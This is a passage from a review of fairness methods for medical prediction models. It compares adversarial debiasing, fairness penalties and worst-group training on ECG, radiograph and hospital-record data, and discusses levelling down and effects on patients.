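Naeem emphasizes that the adversarial model's F1 is 0.082 below that of DA-GAT-v2, and attributes this to a tradeoff between accuracy and fairness. But most of the difference arises because the two models use different networks. Adding the adversary to the same network lowered F1 by 0.019 and AUROC by 0.012, and shrank the gap between men and women by more than half. Women's F1 rose by 0.052 and men's fell by 0.054. Reweighting raised women's F1 by almost as much and lowered men's by about half as much.

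Even the loss of 0.019 is doubtful. About half the patients are women, so the overall F1 should be roughly midway between the men's and women's scores. For the adversarial model, that midpoint is 0.829, which would be a loss of only 0.003.

The equalized-odds gap of 0.092 is also questionable. The adversarial model's equalized-odds and demographic parity gaps, 0.0923 and 0.0812, reappear in a later table for a partial version of DA-GAT-v2. ResNet-50's F1, AUROC and both gaps also reappear for another partial version. Different models are very unlikely to have so many identical figures to four decimal places, so the results need independent replication.

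Naeem also summarizes an earlier study of adversarial debiasing that used a fifth of the same collection and covered only heart attacks in the lower wall of the heart. Debiasing reduced the AUROC gap from 0.15 to 0.08, which points in the same direction.

As with chest radiographs, a strong general model may have less bias to correct. Naeem reports that DeepECG, trained on more than a million ECGs, had true positive rates that differed by no more than 10 points across sex and age groups, and false positive rates that differed by no more than 2. Its developers assessed fairness after training and had not built it into the design.

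### Whether fairness carries over to other hospitals

As with models built on patient records, an image model that is fair at one hospital may not be fair at another. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (*Nature Medicine*, 2024), the main study of this question for images, used six chest radiograph datasets from around the world. Correcting demographic shortcuts produced models that balanced accuracy and fairness well on data like the training data, but that advantage often disappeared on data from other sources. The models that were fairest on data from other sources were often those whose features contained the least demographic information.

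That last result supports adversarial debiasing, provided it removes the information. A small fairness gap at the original hospital is a poor basis for choosing a model for another hospital.

The gaps between groups also depend on the kind of image. In the same study, gaps between age groups and between the sexes were under 2 percentage points for skin images. For retinopathy, a disease of the retina, the share of missed cases differed by 43 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 60 to 80, but by only 3 points between the sexes.

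The newer studies provide little evidence on how well results transfer to other datasets. Haupt and colleagues used a single dataset. Naeem tested DA-GAT-v2 on 10,646 ECGs from a Chinese hospital and found a gap of 0.044, compared with 0.042 on the original data. Naeem did not report the adversarial model's results on the Chinese ECGs.

### When group information is a clinical signal

Demographic information in a model's features isn't always a shortcut. In the radiographs that Franco and colleagues used, 28.5% of patients aged 40 or younger had pleural effusion, compared with 45.6% of those over 60. The heart disease, kidney disease and cancers that cause it are more common in older patients. An adversary that hides age may therefore remove evidence about the disease.

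Equalized odds requires giving the adversary the true outcome as well as the features, which avoids part of this problem, but Haupt and colleagues and Franco and colleagues gave their adversaries only the features. Balanced sampling can have a similar effect, because if pneumonia is equally common in men and women in every training batch, features that predict pneumonia need not predict sex.

Neither remedy helps when a doctor needs to know the patient's group to interpret a measurement. Women normally have a longer corrected QT interval than men. This interval is the time the heart's lower chambers take to contract and recover, adjusted for heart rate. An interval of 455 milliseconds is commonly considered prolonged in a man but normal in a woman. A network that can't distinguish the sexes would classify both patients the same way and misclassify one of them. Naeem makes this objection to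 gradient reversal and trains DA-GAT-v2 to retain information about age and sex.

Keeping age and sex as inputs was not enough to make the model fair. When Naeem kept them but removed the fairness penalty, the gap rose from 0.042 to 0.123 and F1 fell slightly, from 0.895 to 0.891. If these figures are reliable, most of the fairness gain came from the penalty, which did not reduce accuracy.

There is little direct evidence of how much diagnostic information adversaries remove. In the effusion experiment, gradient reversal changed AUROC by an average of only +0.001 across the four classifiers, with individual changes from −0.021 to +0.030. AUROC should have fallen if hiding age removed a lot of diagnostic information, but the adversary may have been too weak to hide age. A better test would be to train the same network with and without the true outcome as an input to the adversary, measure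 how much age information remains, and report AUROC separately for each age group.

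## Which patients gain and lose when the gap closes

A fairness gap can close because predictions improve for the worse-served group, get worse for the better-served group, or get worse for both by different amounts. On three large US databases, stronger fairness penalties usually made predictions worse in every group. Methods that optimize predictions for the worst-served group don't reward closing the gap by making predictions worse, but on hospital records they have rarely done better than ordinary training.

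### Penalties on 25 prediction problems

In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah trained neural networks with fairness penalties of increasing strength. They used records of 198,644 hospital patients at Stanford, 26,170 intensive-care patients in Boston and 8,074,571 patients in a US insurance database. The networks predicted death, long stays and readmission within 30 days, though not every database had all three outcomes. The sensitive attributes were race, sex and age, which gave 25 combinations of database, outcome and attribute.

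Each network minimized

$$L_P + \lambda R,$$

where $R$ grows as each group's scores move away from those of all patients together. Six versions of $R$ covered demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, each with two ways of measuring the distance between scores. The weight $\lambda$ took ten values from 0.001 to 10. Counting repeated runs on different parts of the data, that comes to nearly 13,000 penalized networks.

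With few exceptions, raising the weight on equal opportunity or equalized odds steadily reduced performance in every group, including the groups for which the ordinary model performed worst. Demographic parity penalties had more varied effects and sometimes improved performance for a group. For readmission at Stanford, the ordinary model had an AUROC of 0.66 for Black patients, compared with 0.71 for White and 0.78 for Asian patients. A demographic parity penalty with $\lambda = 3.6$ raised the AUROC for Black patients to 0.69. But the test set contained only about 45 readmissions of Black patients, so the margin of error on each of their two figures is roughly 0.09.

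A penalty can also increase the disparity it is meant to reduce. When the researchers penalized differences in equal opportunity between the sexes for the same outcome, the strongest penalty increased their measure of the violation from 0.0056 to 0.0069.

### Measured effects on calibration and ranking

The ordinary models were well calibrated. For readmission at Stanford, average predicted risk was within 0.8 percentage points of the observed rate in every racial group. Increasing the weight on equal opportunity or equalized odds generally worsened calibration within groups, as the theoretical conflict between calibration and equal error rates would suggest. Demographic parity penalties often had little effect on calibration, though in some cases they worsened it as much as the other penalties did.

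A hospital can fix a calibration error with one correction if the error is the same in every group, such as when a score of 20% means a true risk of 10% for everyone. If that score means a true risk of 25% in one group and 15% in another, any single correction leaves at least one group with the wrong risk. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah found that fairness penalties could create such differences between groups, and that the size of the differences seemed unrelated to how much calibration worsened within groups. When they predicted deaths at Stanford with age as the sensitive attribute, the harm to calibration was concentrated in relatively few age groups.

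The study also measured how accurately the model ranks patients from different groups against each other, which AUROC within each group misses. In the hypothetical hospital, AUROC is 0.85 in group A and 0.77 in group B. An ill patient in group A has a 90% chance of scoring higher than a healthy patient in group B (counting ties as half), while an ill patient in group B has only a 71% chance of scoring higher than a healthy patient in group A. If the hospital gave a fixed number of beds to the patients with the highest scores, that difference would affect who got one. In the sweep, stronger penalties mostly made ranking between groups less accurate. Sometimes the groups' figures converged, with at least one group gaining at the expense of others.

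### What the sweep implies for adversaries and reductions

The sweep did not test adversarial debiasing or the reductions method, but both penalize unfairness during training, as the method it tested does. The adversary's weight works much like $\lambda$. The developer sets it in advance or on a schedule, and training determines the size of the final gap. In the reductions method, the developer chooses the acceptable gap and the algorithm finds the size of the penalty.

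Suppose a penalty equals $\lambda g^2$ for a gap of $g$. Its slope, $2\lambda g$, plays the role of the multiplier in the reductions method. With $\lambda = 10$, the slope is 2 when the gap is 0.10 and 0.2 when the gap is 0.01. The slope is zero only when the gap is zero, so the network keeps giving up some accuracy to reduce any remaining gap. In the reductions method, the multiplier falls towards zero when the gap is within the tolerance.

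Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah acknowledge that fixed penalties may exaggerate the tradeoff compared with explicit constraints. Excessive penalty weights can't fully explain the drop in performance, because performance usually fell steadily as the weight increased, not only at the highest weights. The penalties were also stricter than EGR's constraints because they compared scores across all thresholds, whereas EGR only has to equalize the rates for the decisions it returns. The results are therefore better evidence about an adversary that receives scores and true outcomes than about EGR.

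Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) did test such an adversary in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*. They trained networks on two large public datasets and varied the weight on the adversary and on two penalties. At zero weight, all three methods gave the same network, trained on equal numbers of images from each group. In the main results, which are for the label "no finding", raising the weight didn't improve any performance measure for any group, except that recall sometimes rose with a matching fall in specificity. Large weights did achieve equalized odds, but AUROC dropped a lot and calibration got worse.

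This is less favourable than the small AUROC losses in the 2026 imaging studies. One reason may be the strength of the adversary, since mild adversaries reduced performance only slightly here too. When Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues chose the settings with the best AUROC for the worst-served group, the resulting models had weak penalties and did not close the gaps in error rates. The results are also uncertain because a program extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and in an earlier evaluation on one of the two datasets, it had an F1 of only 54.3% for "no finding".

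### The levelling-down argument

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that levelling down is a common result of how researchers define fairness. Aiming for a small gap with as little loss of overall accuracy as possible does not require that anyone benefit. They illustrate this with cancer screening and show EGR levelling down on income data.

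With invented numbers, suppose a screening model sees 1,000 patients in each of two groups, and 100 in each have cancer. It finds 90 of the cancers in group A and 70 in group B. The hospital could equalize the true positive rates in several ways:

| | Group A: cancers found | Group A: false alarms | Group B: cancers found | Group B: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90 | 90 | 70 | 90 |
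| Ignore two in nine flags in group A | 70 | 70 | 70 | 90 |
| Toss a coin for half of group A | 70 | 270 | 70 | 90 |
| Lower the threshold in group B | 90 | 90 | 90 | 225 |

The coin toss comes from *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024), which points out that random decisions for the better-served group would narrow a performance gap. In this example, they would miss 20 more cancers and triple the false alarms. All three changes give a perfect score on equal opportunity, but only the last finds more cancers, and it also adds 135 false alarms in group B.

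Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell propose minimum rates instead of equal ones. A hospital might require the model to find at least 85% of cancers in every group. Ignoring flags in group A would never help meet that rule. The reductions method could enforce it with little change, because a minimum true positive rate is a linear constraint on an average over a fixed set of patients. Standard adversarial debiasing has no obvious equivalent, because the adversary's loss depends on how well it can tell the groups apart, not on how well the model serves either group. The rule also needs a limit on false alarms, because a model could meet it by flagging everybody.

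### Reasons to care about the gap anyway

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes several philosophers' views that unequal error rates can matter even apart from the total number of errors. Babic and Johnson King hold that fairness requires equal care for each group, and they treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as initial evidence of unequal care. Lazar and Stone think that using a model that works less well for a disadvantaged group can reinforce past injustice, particularly if that injustice caused the difference in performance.

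These views support levelling down less than they may seem to. Lazar and Stone call a model unfair only if its developer could improve it for the disadvantaged group without unreasonably compromising predictions for others. In the screening example, this is a reason to find more cancers in group B, but not to miss cancers in group A. One can also hold that the hospital has a duty to treat its patients equally, but that a more urgent duty, such as preventing avoidable deaths, can override it.

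The ratio of false alarms to missed cases is also an imperfect sign of unequal care because it depends on base rates, as Hellman argues in work that the encyclopedia cites. In the earlier example, a test has equal error rates for two groups with base rates of 15% and 9%. Per 1,000 patients, the first group has 85 false alarms and 30 missed cases, a ratio of 2.8, and the second has 91 and 18, a ratio of 5.1. The ratios differ even though the test satisfies equalized odds exactly.

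Thomsen argues in *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm* that a model's unequal effects are bad because of the harm they cause, not because they depart from parity. In Thomsen's view, equal flag rates, equal accuracy and equal ratios of errors all face levelling-down objections. Groups still matter on this account, because the same error can do more harm to people who are already vulnerable.

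Some gaps close because performance improves for the worse-served group. In the image benchmark by Tan and colleagues, LAFTR improved performance for both groups on three of seven datasets. Whether this is possible depends on why the model serves one group worse. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (2023) describes different causes that need different remedies. If the model is too simple, a more flexible one may help the worse-served group. If the relationship between symptoms and disease differs between groups, separate models or additional measurements may help. If the recorded diagnoses are wrong, the developer needs better labels. A fairness constraint doesn't supply the missing information, although it can sometimes offset a known bias in the labels.

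### Training for the worst-served group

An alternative objective, minimax fairness, leaves out the gap entirely. If $e_g(h)$ is the error of classifier $h$ in group $g$, the goal is

$$\min_h \max_g e_g(h).$$

Suppose two patient groups have error rates of 10% and 20%. Raising the lower rate to 20% would close the gap but would not reduce the maximum error rate.

The best-known training method for this goal is a form of distributionally robust optimization (DRO). It gives each group a weight and, after each batch of patients, multiplies that weight by $e^{\eta \times \text{loss}}$, using the group's own loss. If $\eta = 1$ and two groups have losses of 0.3 and 0.1, the first group's weight grows by 22% relative to the second's. EGR updates its multipliers in a similar way, but uses violations of a fairness limit rather than each group's loss.

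Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, tested DRO and simpler alternatives on five prediction tasks. The alternatives were training a separate model for each group, training on batches with equal numbers from each group, and choosing settings by the result for the worst-served group. The data covered 212,140 hospital patients at Stanford and two sets of intensive-care patients (21,139 and 30,680 people).

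Almost nothing consistently beat ordinary training on all the patients. For deaths at Stanford, where the ordinary model's AUROC was 0.827, the researchers found these exceptions:

- Balanced batches reduced calibration error for Black patients by 0.0035, from 0.0065.
- Separate models improved calibration for the two youngest age groups, and DRO slightly improved it for the oldest.
- Choosing settings by the worst group's AUROC raised overall AUROC by about 0.007. It also raised AUROC by 0.007 for women and by 0.013 for patients of "other" race or ethnicity, but it didn't raise the worst group's AUROC and it increased overall calibration error.

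With so many comparisons, a few improvements of this size could appear by chance. DRO across age groups made predictions worse, particularly for younger patients.

One difficulty is deciding which group is worst served. About 4.1% of Stanford patients aged 75 to 90 died in hospital, compared with 0.6% of those aged 30 to 45. A model that used each age group's death rate as the predicted risk for everyone in it would have a cross-entropy loss of 0.17 in the older group and 0.04 in the younger one. Training to reduce the highest group loss therefore focuses on older patients, even if the model already predicts their outcomes as well as the data allow. The researchers tried an adjustment for this and a version of DRO guided by AUROC, but neither changed the overall conclusion.

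On chest radiographs, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues found that DRO and two other methods meant to help badly served patients did no better than balanced training. Balanced training sometimes beat ordinary training, especially on AUROC.

Later work gives little reason to expect much more from rebalancing. *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction* (2024) reports that oversampling women left the gap between the sexes in place and could lower overall performance. In 2026, Kumar and Rose found no consistent gain in AUROC from rebalancing heart-failure data. However, *Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction* (2022) reports that a model trained on everyone may not be best for a small group. For deaths in hospital, recall was 0.50 for Black patients and 0.61 overall.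 Recall at one threshold can rise just because a model flags more people, so a gain in recall is weaker evidence of a better model than a gain in AUROC.

Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues suggest collecting more data from the badly served groups, or collecting measurements that better predict those groups' outcomes. They note that worst-group methods might help more when the dataset is smaller or the model simpler than theirs.

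### One tradeoff per 1,000 patients

The Stanford readmission figures can illustrate how closing a gap might affect patients. About 58 of every 1,000 Black patients and 49 of every 1,000 White patients were readmitted. The error rates below are assumptions. They come from treating the risk scores of patients who were and weren't readmitted as bell curves of equal width, spaced to match the ordinary model's AUROCs of 0.66 for Black patients and 0.71 for White patients. The thresholds initially give both groups a false positive rate of 20%. At those thresholds, the model would find 40% of readmissions among Black patients and 48% among White patients.

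| Per 1,000 patients in each group | Black: missed | Black: false alarms | White: missed | White: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 35 | 188 | 26 | 190 |
| Find fewer White cases | 35 | 188 | 29 | 190 |
| Flag more Black patients | 30 | 245 | 26 | 190 |
| Move both thresholds | 33 | 216 | 27 | 165 |

The last three rows all equalize the true positive rates. Only the row that finds fewer White cases also equalizes the false positive rates and so satisfies equalized odds, but it misses about four more readmissions and helps no patients.

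Flagging more Black patients finds between four and five more readmissions and adds 57 false alarms, or about 12.5 for each extra readmission found. If a missed readmission is as harmful as five false alarms, the change does net harm equivalent to 34 false alarms, but if it is as harmful as 20, the change does net good of the same size. In the second case, the hospital should flag more White patients too, because each extra readmission found among them would initially add only about 14 false alarms. Doing so would reopen the gap but leave both groups better off than at the starting point.

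Moving both thresholds mostly shifts flags from White patients to Black patients. Black patients get about two fewer missed cases and 28 more false alarms, while White patients get about two more missed cases and 25 fewer false alarms. The total number of flags hardly changes, which matters if the hospital has a fixed number of nurses to follow patients up. Total harm also hardly changes if errors harm both groups equally, but it falls if a missed readmission is worse for Black patients, for instance because they have less access to care after discharge.

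The harm of a false alarm depends on what the hospital does with a flag. If a nurse phones the patient, the extra 57 false alarms mostly take up staff time, and some of those patients may welcome the call. If a flag delays discharge, each false alarm keeps a patient in hospital longer and exposes them to infection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about predictions of reoffending, where more false positives among Black inmates seem unfair if they lead to detention but not if they lead to helpful services.

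### Evidence from clinical use

In the main clinical studies of both methods, Liu and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, Kennedy and colleagues, and the Oxford researchers compared predictions with outcomes already on file, so the debiased models didn't change any patient's care. None of the studies in Gadhoumi and colleagues' review tested its model in real clinical use. That review ends in November 2022, so a hospital may since have run a trial or put either method into routine use. But the published gains and losses are changes in predictions, not measured changes in health.

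Equal predictions may not lead to equal care. Suppose a model finds 80% of ill patients in each of two groups, and staff follow up 90% of those flagged in one group and 60% in the other. Then 72% of ill patients in the first group get care and 48% in the second, although the model satisfies equal opportunity. Albright, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found a similar problem in bail decisions, where judges were more likely to override a risk tool's recommendation and impose cash bail when the defendant was Black.

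Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have "at best a nebulous relationship with real-world outcomes for people". That may be too sweeping for a screening tool, where a missed flag can directly delay a diagnosis. Still, a trial of a debiased model should record whom the model flagged in each group, who received the follow-up, and what happened to their health.
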